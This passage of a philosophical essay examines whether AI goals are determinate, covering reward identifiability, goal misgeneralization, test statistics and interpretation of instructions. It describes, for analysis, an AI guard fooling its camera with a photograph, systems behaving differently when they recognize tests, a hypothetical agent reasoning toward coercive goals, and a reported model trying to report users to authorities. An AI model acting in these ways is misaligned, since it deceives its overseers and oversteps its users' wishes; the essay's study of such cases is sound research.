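The first is potential shaping. Give each state s a credit Φ(s), and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows, where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay:

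R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves. Suppose a room has a credit of 100, everywhere else has none, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Entering the room earns 90 extra points. Leaving on the next step loses 100, which is worth 90 at the moment of entering, so the visit gains nothing. This works for any building layout. But if we give the new reward to a system with a discount rate of 0.5, the loss from leaving is worth only 50 on entry. Each visit now gains 40 points, so the system has a reason to visit the room that the original agent didn't have.

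The second kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose pressing a button produces a coin half the time and nothing otherwise. The true reward is 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing, which averages 0.5. A rival reward of −99.5 for a coin and 100.5 for nothing also averages 0.5, so an agent with either reward would press the button equally readily. If the odds of a coin rise to 51 percent, the true reward averages 0.51, but the rival averages −1.5. An agent with the rival reward would then stop pressing the button if doing nothing earned 0.

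| Change to the reward | Same environment | Environment works differently | Different discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can matter |
| Move reward between outcomes | Harmless | Can matter | Harmless |
| Other changes that keep the best policy the same | Harmless if only the best policy matters | Can matter | Can matter |

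Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number are the only changes to a reward that are harmless in every environment. If the reward depends only on the current state, as Amin and Singh assume, the only potential shaping left is adding a constant, so the two results agree. Skalse and Abate also prove that data from one environment can't guarantee a usable reward in another, however slightly the two differ. The same is true if the discount rate changes, however slightly.

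These are worst cases, and the rival reward for the button is bizarre. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidates can help. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, not the outcome, nobody can move reward between outcomes. A preference for simple rewards may help too, although it can't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Any such restriction is safe only if the agent's real reward satisfies it.

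Later work has extended the theory in two directions. People don't seem to discount the future at a constant rate, and Skalse and Abate (2025) study agents that don't, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. Other researchers have combined data from several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if the environments work differently enough. Their method tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one where another demonstration would add the most information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

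This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, since Villin and colleagues use several environments and only consider rewards that depend on the state and action. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the researcher has listed. With only color and shape on the list, their method could not have discovered that an agent was seeking brightness in the green part of the image, as some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents were. They further assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and the error in the transferred reward can grow in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that. More environments can therefore resolve the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, but separating the planner from the reward still depends on an assumption.

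### A diamond and a picture of a diamond

Goals that lead to the same behavior on every input are easy to confuse with goals that lead to different behavior only on rare inputs. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and watches it through a camera. Its goal might be to keep the diamond in the vault, or to keep a diamond in the camera's picture. On an ordinary day, either goal would lead it to lock the door.

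Suppose also that the system controls a robot arm and that someone has left a photograph of the diamond nearby. When a thief arrives, a system with the second goal could hold the photograph in front of the camera and let the thief take the diamond. A system with the first goal would have no reason to do this. The two goals therefore lead to different actions in this scene, and a tester who thought of it could build it. The ambiguity is experimental in Amin and Singh's sense, although their theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that the agent can tell which state it is in.

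Random testing would probably miss the difference. If the goals recommend different actions in one situation in a million, a test of 10,000 random situations has a 99 percent chance of including none of them. A system that meets a billion random situations in use will face about 1,000 where the goals conflict. The real number could be higher, because a capable system with the second goal might go looking for a photograph.

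A simpler guard might have no arm and be able only to sound an alarm. It could make the same choice for every possible picture, whichever goal it had, and be equally safe either way. But if its developers wrote down "keep a diamond in the picture" as its goal and trained a successor with a robot arm to pursue that goal, the successor would have a reason to use the photograph.

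## The argument that only behavior in deployment matters

Deflationists think that the diamond guard with only an alarm is a typical case, and that once we know how a system will behave, no further question about its goal matters for safety. At its strongest, their argument has five steps:

1. An AI system can do harm only through what it does in the situations it meets.
2. Its policy determines what it does in each situation.
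3. If no fact decides between two accounts of its goal, both accounts fit the same policy.
4. The system will therefore do the same harm whichever account we choose.
5. So developers need to get the system's behavior right in the situations it will meet, and they don't also need to get the content of a goal right.

Step 1 seems to leave out the case where someone copies a goal from one system into a successor. A deflationist can answer that any harm would come from the successor's behavior, which its developers should check separately.

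The fullest statement of this view is the section "Against goal realism" in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope's essay criticizing attempts to count an AI system's possible goals.

### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

Goal realism is the view that an AI system's goals are real inner causes of its behavior. In the simplest version, the system has a "goal slot" that holds a goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve that goal. If someone changed the contents of the slot from "coin" to "wall", the engine would start pursuing walls just as skillfully.

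Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behavior. On this view, training gives a system many habits that are useful in different situations, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. The system might even describe itself as having a goal, but the goal is derived from the behavior.

They attack realism because it could rescue the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we may assign equal probabilities to the possible causes of something, but not to its effects. If goals cause behavior, Huemer's rule would let someone count possible goals without accepting the absurd results of counting possible behaviors. Belrose later called the section "an argument in the alternative", since anyone who already rejects this way of assigning probabilities can ignore the section.

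They argue that goal slots are inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts suited to its actual task. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than building it from reusable parts, so they don't expect training to produce a separate slot. They also use an imaginary hospital planning system to argue that even an explicit inner objective may be a poor description of what the whole system does.

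Critics can accept much of this. A commenter on the essay points out that some change to a person's brain could presumably make them coherently pursue different goals, even if the brain has no distinct place where goals are stored. People also scheme against those who selected them for good behavior. *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, an essay by a researcher who worries about how to give powerful AI any particular goal, denies assuming that practical systems will be cleanly organized around a single objective.

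Whether goals are real causes is also a separate question from whether their content is precise. Some group of weights could cause an agent to run toward coins even if there were no fact about whether the agent was aiming at coins or at coin-like patches of pixels. Neither accepting nor rejecting goal slots settles whether content is indeterminate, so Belrose and Pope need a further argument about content, which they take from a dispute about frogs.

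### A frog, a fly and a black dot

Frogs snap at flies and eat them. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will eat equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, asked whether a real frog is aiming at flies or at black dots.

One answer is that evolution selected frogs for catching flies, so flies are what the frog is trying to catch. Fodor thought that this answer depended too much on the word "for". If evolution selects frogs that catch flies, and the flies are the black dots, then it also selects frogs that catch black dots. Saying that it selected them *for* catching flies adds a claim about what would happen if some black dots weren't flies. In a pond where most of the dots were BB pellets, evolution would still favor frogs that snapped at flies, but not frogs that snapped at any dot.

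Fodor could think of only two things that might make such a claim true. The first is a selector with a purpose. A grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell is selecting for market value, even if the zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, because she is trying to make money. Natural selection has no purpose. The second is a law about which traits win, but Fodor doubted that any exist, because whether a trait helps depends on the animal's or plant's surroundings. For example, being green may hide an animal on a leaf but not on sand.

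Fodor assumed that creatures really have beliefs and intentions, and concluded that selection couldn't explain the content of those beliefs and intentions. He went on to conclude that natural selection couldn't explain which traits living things have. Harnad objected in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* that by "select for" Darwin meant only that a trait helps its owner reproduce in a given environment.

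AI developers are more like the grandmother than like nature, because they have a purpose in mind. In CoinRun, they rewarded agents for reaching the coin, and that purpose settles what the training was for. But the agents ran to the right anyway, so the selector's purpose doesn't determine what the resulting system will do.

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, keeps Darwin's theory and gives up precise content instead. In Rosenberg's view, nature only selects against traits, never *for* them. It removes whatever does too badly and lets the rest through. For example, hemoglobin carries oxygen in blood and also reflects red light. Biologists don't need a law that favors oxygen carriers over red things, because chemistry and local conditions explain why animals would suffer if hemoglobin carried oxygen badly but needn't suffer if it were another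 color.

Rosenberg thinks this filter is also the only natural process that could give a brain state its content. If no pellets ever reached the pond, the filter couldn't distinguish a state about flies from a state about flies or pellets. Rosenberg concludes that no theory of content has to make the distinction. He writes that "indeterminacy rules" for mental states, and holds that both the frog's thoughts and our own are less precise than our sentences about them.

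Someone who thinks that content also depends on how a brain uses its states can resist this conclusion. Rosenberg replies that 50 years of work have produced no successful, purely causal theory of content. That is some evidence that precise content doesn't exist, but it could also mean that the problem is hard.

Belrose and Pope apply Rosenberg's answer to AI. They think Fodor's realism made evolution's task look impossibly difficult, and that pessimists about AI make the same mistake about training. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave the right way in the scenarios they are likely to encounter, and that such systems have the right aims "in every sense that matters in practice".

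But the frog example combines two different problems. Suppose some frogs can tell flies from pellets and others can't. They will behave differently as soon as someone throws pellets into the pond, so until then we only lack evidence. Now suppose a frog snaps at both. We can still ask whether it wants flies and is making a mistake, or wants dots and is succeeding. This is Kripke's problem of error again, and throwing in more pellets won't settle it. Anyone who looks after the frog mainly needs to know whether it will swallow pellets, which is a question about behavior.

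Rosenberg's account of selection shows why a good record isn't enough to answer that question. A harmful gene can sit next to a useful one on a chromosome, and selection can't remove it as long as parents pass on the two together. Once the chromosome breaks between them, some offspring inherit the harmful gene without the useful one, and selection can begin to act against it. In CoinRun, running to the right was similarly linked to reaching the coin until the researchers moved the coin.

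### Possible scenarios and likely ones

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario. They add that even if it could, such a change "would have zero practical consequences".

Goals may not depend on behavior in this way. The same footnote suggests that a change in an agent's surroundings might change its goal without changing its brain. If so, two identical agents, one trained among coins and the other among perfect fakes, could have different goals yet do the same thing in every scenario. The point about consequences still holds, because the difference between the agents would be harmless unless somebody copied their goals into another system.

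The practical claim in the main text is much stronger than the point about consequences:

- **Footnote:** if two goals lead to the same behavior in every *possible* scenario, the difference between them has no practical consequences.
- **Main text:** if a system behaves well in every *likely* scenario, its aims are right for all practical purposes.

The footnote's claim is nearly a truism, but the main text's claim is a guess about which scenarios will matter. Two goals can lead to the same behavior in every likely scenario but different behavior in an unlikely one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* distinguishes wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it within a certain time. Players with these goals might play identically until time began to run out.

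Goal misgeneralization occurs in scenarios that are possible but unlikely. For example, as long as every level had its coin at the right-hand end, an agent that ran right behaved well in every scenario it was likely to meet.

A commenter on the essay suggested that human evolution shows the same gap. Our ancestors' desires led them to have enough children in the conditions they lived in. The commenter cites fertility rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China, less than half the rate that keeps a population stable. Fertility fell much too fast for evolution to have given people new desires. Belrose and Pope could correctly reply that evolution never had a goal for humans to depart from, but anyone who had predicted our behavior from our ancestors' would still have been wrong.

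Human beings also created many of the conditions that changed their behavior, such as cities and contraceptives. AI systems can change their own deployment distribution too. Suppose developers test a coding assistant on programs that people wrote. After a company has used it for a year, the assistant may have written much of the company's code, and it would then spend most of its time extending its own work. Some systems might also seek out unusual situations, as the diamond guard might look for a photograph. Developers therefore need to know a good deal about how a system behaves before they can tell which scenarios it is likely to meet.

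Users also affect the distribution. An input that nobody would type by accident becomes common once someone discovers that it defeats a safeguard and tells other people.

### What clean tests leave open

Rare failures would be a problem even if the deployment distribution never changed. Suppose that developers draw 10,000 test situations at random from the ones that a system will meet in use, and it handles all of them well. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of a clean record is:

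(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. A system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than one time in 20. The developers can therefore be 95 percent confident, in the statistician's sense, that the rate is no higher than 0.03 percent. At 100 million uses a day, however, that rate would mean 30,000 daily failures.

In general, n clean tests leave a possible failure rate of up to about 3/n:

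| Clean tests | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. How much the failures matter also depends on what goes wrong. Thousands of wrong dates might be tolerable, but a single serious attack on a power grid would not be. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey point out in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong objective poses a different kind of risk from one that stops doing anything useful, because it can use those abilities to pursue that objective.

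The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. That assumption fails if the system can recognize tests and behaves differently during them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, since appearing helpful may serve a system with the wrong objective. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar point about job-seekers and politicians, who often misrepresent their motives to be chosen.

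Belrose and Pope are less worried because they think deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want. Otherwise, they say, it wouldn't be economically useful. Another commenter thinks it is useful because people have become fairly good at guessing how networks will generalize, and because they collect more varied data and retrain a network when it does something unwanted. Moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels was one such repair. If the commenter is right, good behavior depends partly on somebody noticing the bad behavior first. That works for common mistakes, but it is little help with a failure that does irreversible damage the first time.

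### Optimism is a separate claim

A deflationist can accept all of this and reply that each of these problems is a shortage of evidence. The coding assistant's policy already determines what it will do with its own code. There is a fact about how often the system will fail in 100 million uses, and about what it does when it classifies an input as real use rather than a test.

This argument is a good defense of the view that indeterminacy adds nothing, but it doesn't support the claim that good behavior in likely scenarios is enough. A safe system has to behave acceptably in the situations it actually meets, including those its developers considered unlikely.

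Deflationists therefore don't have to be optimists. Someone could agree with Rosenberg that no goal has precise content and still expect advanced AI to do something terrible in an untested situation. Belrose and Pope are deflationists and optimists, but their optimism needs separate evidence about how training generalizes. They acknowledge that it is a major open question which of a system's learned patterns of behavior will have more influence in different out-of-distribution situations.

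### Aiming at an objective or at good generalization

Alignment researchers are similarly divided. Some want to give a system the right inner objective, while others aim directly at good behavior in new situations.

Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) sets out the first approach. It focuses mainly on a network that has learned to search for actions that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Developers need a training objective that would be good for people even if a system pursued it perfectly (what Hubinger calls outer alignment), and they need the network's inner objective to agree with it (inner alignment). The system must also pursue its objective competently in new situations.

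Rohin Shah, who led the research on the agent that followed the wrong leader, favors focusing on how systems generalize. In this approach, the training objective only has to reward the right behavior in training situations. Developers then try to ensure that the system behaves acceptably in all other situations, whether or not it has an inner objective.

Abram Demski, in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), attributes the split partly to a disagreement about what could go wrong. Hubinger assumes that the most important catastrophes would be intentional, meaning they would come from a misaligned objective. The generalization approach relies less on this assumption. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* imagines a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, in which case checking the researcher's objective would reveal nothing wrong.

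Both approaches ultimately judge a system by its behavior. Hubinger defines an aligned agent as one that doesn't take actions we would judge to be bad or dangerous, so the right inner objective is a means of preventing such actions. Shah's approach requires acceptable behavior in all situations, which is a higher standard than requiring it only in the likely scenarios Belrose and Pope consider. Researchers can evidently set inner goals aside and still take unlikely situations seriously.

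A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* proposes defining the inner objective by behavior too. The inner objective would be whatever fits the agent's actions in every possible environment, as in Amin and Singh's theorem, while the behavioral objective would be whatever fits its actions in the environments actually tried. The two could then differ only because of missing evidence. Another commenter doubts that such an inner objective exists, because of the familiar problem of separating the agent from its environment.

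Other researchers doubt that a perfectly matched inner objective is worth aiming for. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* argues that complete inner alignment on one kind of goal "seems difficult and anti-natural", that nobody has ever observed it, and that it doesn't seem necessary.

A developer who can't run 300 million tests still has one reason to care about the inner objective. If the developer could find out what a system was pursuing, and how competently, that knowledge would help predict its behavior in many situations, including some that no test had covered.

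## The argument that unfixed goals make new behavior unpredictable

Knowing a system's goal helps predict its behavior only if there is a fact about what that goal is. Opponents of deflationism can build an argument on this. Suppose no fact settles whether a CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level. When someone moves the coin, the two goals require different moves. According to the argument, if nothing fixes which goal the agent has, nothing fixes what it will do. Even someone who knew everything about the agent couldn't predict its behavior, so the danger would go beyond a lack of evidence.

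### The weights still produce a move

The argument assumes that only the content of a goal could determine what the agent does. But a trained network computes its move from its weights and the numbers in the image, without first looking up the content of its goal.

One of the two-weight networks described earlier predicted a reward of 0.2 for a coin alone and 0.8 for a wall alone. An agent that heads for whichever has the higher predicted reward will go to the wall when the two are apart. We can predict this without deciding whether the 0.2 is for coins or for coin-like patches of pixels. If the two predictions were equal, a tie-breaking rule or a random number would determine where the agent goes.

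A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program usually draws one at random. With the same weights, input and random seed, the program should draw the same one. Parallel hardware sometimes adds numbers in a different order, and the rounding errors can change a word, but that has nothing to do with what the words mean.

The strong claim is therefore false. There is no fact about whether a river is trying to reach the sea or just lower ground, but we can still predict that if someone digs a deep pit in its path, the water will run into it.

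The argument's description of its own example is also wrong. If two goals fit everything an agent would do, and the agent pursues them without mistakes, they never require different moves in any situation it could face. An opponent can still count the coin as a possible goal by treating some moves as mistakes. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin wants it but is bad at getting it. But this explanation must still fit the moves the agent makes, so it doesn't make those moves uncertain.

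In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. All the data from before midnight fit both, so Arvan makes the similarly bold claim that no research could tell them apart in time.

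A network that can't detect the date or its own power couldn't follow the second rule. For one that could, the problem is missing evidence, as it was with the essay's claim about misaligned interpretations. The argument would also make bridges unpredictable, since all our evidence about a bridge fits the hypothesis that it will collapse next Tuesday. Engineers dismiss that hypothesis because they know how bridges work. Whether researchers can learn enough about how networks work is a practical question that can't be settled by counting rival hypotheses.

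### Sums longer than any in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus to language models. A model's training examples correspond to the sums a person has already done. They argue that even perfect performance on these examples doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule. Passing a test on new examples doesn't establish it either, because the test only adds more examples to a finite list.

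They illustrate this by training small language models on 50,000 addition problems each, then testing them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, ordinary text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, numbers split into columns | 6 digits | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
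| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with Abacus positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The Abacus method marks each digit with its place in the number, which helps the model line up units with units and tens with tens, but it doesn't include a rule for carrying.

Spelling out the rule wasn't enough either. Given a step-by-step procedure for adding one digit at a time, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit answers came with the correct steps.

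Barman and colleagues say that the plus and quus problem predicts this collapse. But Kripke's skeptic makes no prediction about behavior. The person in the puzzle gives the right answer, 125, and the skeptic still asks what makes it right. The same question would arise for a model that could add million-digit numbers perfectly. If the puzzle applies equally to success and failure, the failures can't be evidence for the skeptic's conclusion.

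The paper moves between two claims. The first is that finite use doesn't *justify* extending a word one way rather than another. The second is that, if use is all there is to meaning, "no further fact determines the correct extension". The experiments support a practical version of the first claim, since a high score on short sums poorly predicted performance on longer ones. They don't test the second, because the researchers had to assume that addition was the correct extension in order to mark the long answers wrong.

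They also write the skeptic's position as a constraint on probabilities. If σ is what someone has seen within the training range, and x and y are two possibilities outside it, then:

P(x | σ) ≈ P(y | σ)

An observer who obeyed this constraint couldn't predict anything beyond the training range. But the constraint applies to conclusions drawn from the training record alone, and developers know more than that. Adding Abacus positions raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the longest sums from 0 to 34 percent, although the problems were of the same kind and the meaning of the plus sign hadn't changed. Barman and colleagues credit the inductive bias that the positions supply. Their explanation is about how the network works, and it leads to predictions about other networks.

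The failures are predictable. Someone who has seen the table could predict with some confidence that another small model trained on ordinary text will fail when the numbers get four digits longer. Since the researchers always took each model's most probable output, a model that gets a sum wrong should give the same wrong answer if they ask again.

Kripke's problem of error remains, since there may be no fact about whether such a model is adding badly or computing some other function that matches addition only on short numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can apply the procedure. Experiments could separate those two problems. If it were still an open question which function the model was computing, the answer would not affect the digits it printed.

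### Predicting without a goal

A more modest argument is that when a system has no definite goal, people can't use its goal to predict its behavior. Suppose that CoinRun levels vary in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the background is dark or the first obstacle is a buzzsaw. That makes 2^20, or about a million, kinds of level. If an agent always pursues the coin, a developer who knows this can predict where it will go in all of them. If it goes for the coin in half of them and the wall in the rest, with no simple pattern, the developer may have to test every kind or work out how the weights combine the features.

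There may be no fact about whether such an agent's goal is the coin or the wall. A developer who assumed it was the coin would be wrong half the time, so it is worth finding out when an agent has no fixed goal.

A deflationist can reply that new behavior is hard to predict because the policy is complicated, not because there is no fact about which goal the agent has. An agent that runs to anything that looks like a coin is easy to predict, even if nothing settles whether it wants coins or coin-like patches. Prediction also doesn't require naming a single goal. Brown and Young predicted an agent's behavior by fitting a score to each object.

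A precise goal doesn't guarantee predictable behavior either. The Charter that Baines and colleagues wrote for their ship dispatchers ranks the qualified crews by how few runs they have had this year and then applies a list of tie-breakers, so it gives exactly one answer whenever any crew qualifies. Models trained on it still abandoned it easily. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight special rules, and then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four. The models followed the other four rules less as fine-tuning went on, even though those rules were perfectly clear.

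The deflationist seems right about what causes the difficulty. But an agent with a messy policy will often lack a definite goal too, so a developer who can't find a goal that fits has a reason to test more widely.

### Instructions a system has to interpret

Indeterminacy matters more when a system receives its goal in words. The words are then part of its input, and the system has to act even where their meaning doesn't determine what it should do.

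*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and that a couple had got in and insisted on going to the lobby. It locked the couple in. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there now risked doing more harm than good. The law doesn't specify how to weigh confinement against infection, so nobody could have derived either decision from its meaning.

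Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that this problem affects every rule and goal. Each has an unlimited, or at least unspecifiable, number of valid readings, including some that the people who wrote it would hate. A second rule about how to read the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to interpret the second rule too. They add that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world. A Go program that finds a startling way to win poses little danger because it can act only on the board.

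The argument shows that no text can guarantee how a reader will apply it, but not that a given machine is equally likely to adopt any reading. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will presumably share many of our habits of interpretation, and researchers can measure how closely its interpretations match ours.

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' answers differed in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about wanting only what benefits humanity, they differed in more than 85 percent. This standard is strict, since one differing answer out of five counts as disagreement, and some of the differing answers may have been mistakes. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the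 models to interpret the rule in the same way, for example narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies lists of principles for choosing the better of two answers. It calls such a list "not yet an executable decision rule" because the list has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. When a language model used the principles to judge the answers directly, its choice matched a simple majority vote of the same principles only 73 percent of the time.

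Different models also agreed only 73 percent of the time about which answer a single principle favored, but agreement within a single model was only 81 percent. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from inconsistency within each model. For that reason, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats indeterminacy for one reader and disagreement between readers as separate quantities.

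When the words leave a question open, a model's training history may still show how it will answer. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of those preferences. Each model generalized in line with the explanation in its documents. The cheese examples didn't determine which value a model would adopt, but someone who knew which documents it had trained on could have made a good guess.

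Companies' published guidelines leave many such questions open. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set principles in these guidelines against each other, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed consistently in which values they put first, so testing can reveal something about how each model handles questions the guidelines leave open.

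Interpretations that a system reaches only after long reasoning may be harder to test for. The essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* imagines an AI agent called SuperClaude, trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. SuperClaude often finishes part of a task and asks itself why it was doing that part, to decide what to do next. Usually the answer is that a user requested it. But SuperClaude might go on to ask why it follows users' requests.

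The system could conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its creators intended. It could decide that "helpfulness" only means following whatever suggestions appear earlier in its text, so it doesn't need humans. Or it could decide that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. The essay calls these conclusions "very hard to predict". If the system has a memory, it could keep acting on a conclusion long after reaching it. The essay's author had found no experiments that tested this directly by September 2025.

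A deflationist can say that the weights determine what SuperClaude will conclude from any starting point, and that developers could run it many times and tally its conclusions. That is correct, so the unpredictability is a shortage of evidence about the policy. But developers often write instructions because they can't test everything, and they rely on the meaning of the instructions to cover the untested cases. Where that meaning is indeterminate, the instructions can't cover those cases. Indeterminacy in the text therefore makes a practical difference, even though the system's behavior is still definite.

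### When every reading recommends the same act

Vague instructions can still be a good guide to behavior. Suppose a hospital tells a delivery robot not to harm patients, and nothing settles which of three things "harm" covers.

| Situation | Injury only | Injury or distress | Injury, distress or loss of privacy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient has fallen in the robot's path | Stop | Stop | Stop | 0 |
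| A patient who is afraid of robots asks it not to bring in fresh towels | Go in | Stay out | Stay out | 0.92 |
| A stranger asks which room a patient is in | Answer | Answer | Refuse | 0.92 |

The robot will stop for the fallen patient whichever of these readings it follows, even if it switches between them from day to day or no fact determines which one it follows. So we can predict what it will do without knowing its goal. In the other two situations we can't predict its behavior, at least not from the instruction.

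The last column uses a measure from He and colleagues, who apply it to verdicts on whether a response follows a rule. If P(y) is the share of reasonable interpreters who choose y, their disagreement is:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

This entropy is zero when everyone agrees. For a split of one to two, it is −(1/3 × log₂ 1/3 + 2/3 × log₂ 2/3), or about 0.92. A hospital could use the entropy to find situations where it needs to clarify the instruction or test the robot.

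The prediction about the fallen patient depends on two assumptions. The first is that the robot can see the patient and act on the instruction, which the hospital can check with a dummy in a corridor. The second is that the list of readings includes every one the robot might adopt. Badea and Artus would doubt the second, since they expect clever machines to find readings that nobody thought of. If the robot decided that patients are safest locked in their rooms, the table would not help. Whether it would ever decide that depends on its policy, and more evidence could help answer the question.

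### Cases the designers never considered

Sometimes the designers' intentions are indeterminate. The CoinRun designers wanted the agent to get the coin, so when it ran past a coin that someone had moved, it was clearly doing the wrong thing. But in a level with no coin, the agent could run to the end, stand still or search every corner, and the designers may never have had a view about which it should do.

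Badea and Artus describe a similar case in American football. In the game's early decades, some teams linked arms in a V shape in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited this "flying wedge", and it worked very well, but it made the game dangerous and dull, so officials banned it. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realized how much they valued skill and flair until the wedge threatened them. If so, the existing rules and intentions may not have settled whether the first team to try it was playing wrongly.

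Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it thought they were doing something "egregiously immoral". He et al. note that the company had not explicitly programmed this behavior. They suggest that a principle about choosing responses that are less risky for humanity could be read as encouraging it, though they admit that a causal link is hard to establish. Researchers could measure how often the model tried to report users without agreeing on whether doing so was an error.

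Whether a behavior counts as goal misgeneralization therefore depends on what the developers intended as well as on what the system does. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* points out that the network generalized in its own way from the data it received, and that the result is a mistake only relative to the developers' intentions. If they intended nothing either way, there may be no fact about whether the system made a mistake.

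Unfixed goals make it hard to estimate a failure rate. Suppose a system does well in 9,900 of 10,000 tests, and its designers can't say whether the other 100 results are acceptable. The failure rate in the tests is then between 0 and 1 percent. Another million tests would show more precisely how common the unclear cases are, but not whether they are failures.

Asking the designers may help. If they immediately agree on an answer, they probably already had a relevant intention that nobody had asked about. But more opinions don't always produce agreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. People kept disagreeing about many of the examples even as the researchers collected more judgments and provided more context.

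Kripke's answer to the skeptic was that a community keeps correcting its members. Barman and colleagues observe that a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments about particular cases. That record may contain nothing relevant to a case like the flying wedge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions about a wide variety of cases, much as courts build up precedents. Each decision gives testers a new standard, but it doesn't change what the model does until someone retrains the model or adds the decision to its instructions.

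## What the difference changes for goal probes and deception detectors

Indeterminacy seems most likely to make a practical difference to the tools researchers are building to detect a system's goals or beliefs. Testers can compare a system's behavior with what its designers wanted, but researchers can only check these tools against the system's actual goals and beliefs. If there is no fact about whether the system has a particular goal or belief, there is nothing for a tool to detect correctly.

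### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how strongly a system pursues a goal by watching its behavior. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their score measures how much better we predict the system's behavior by assuming it is pursuing the goal than by guessing at random.

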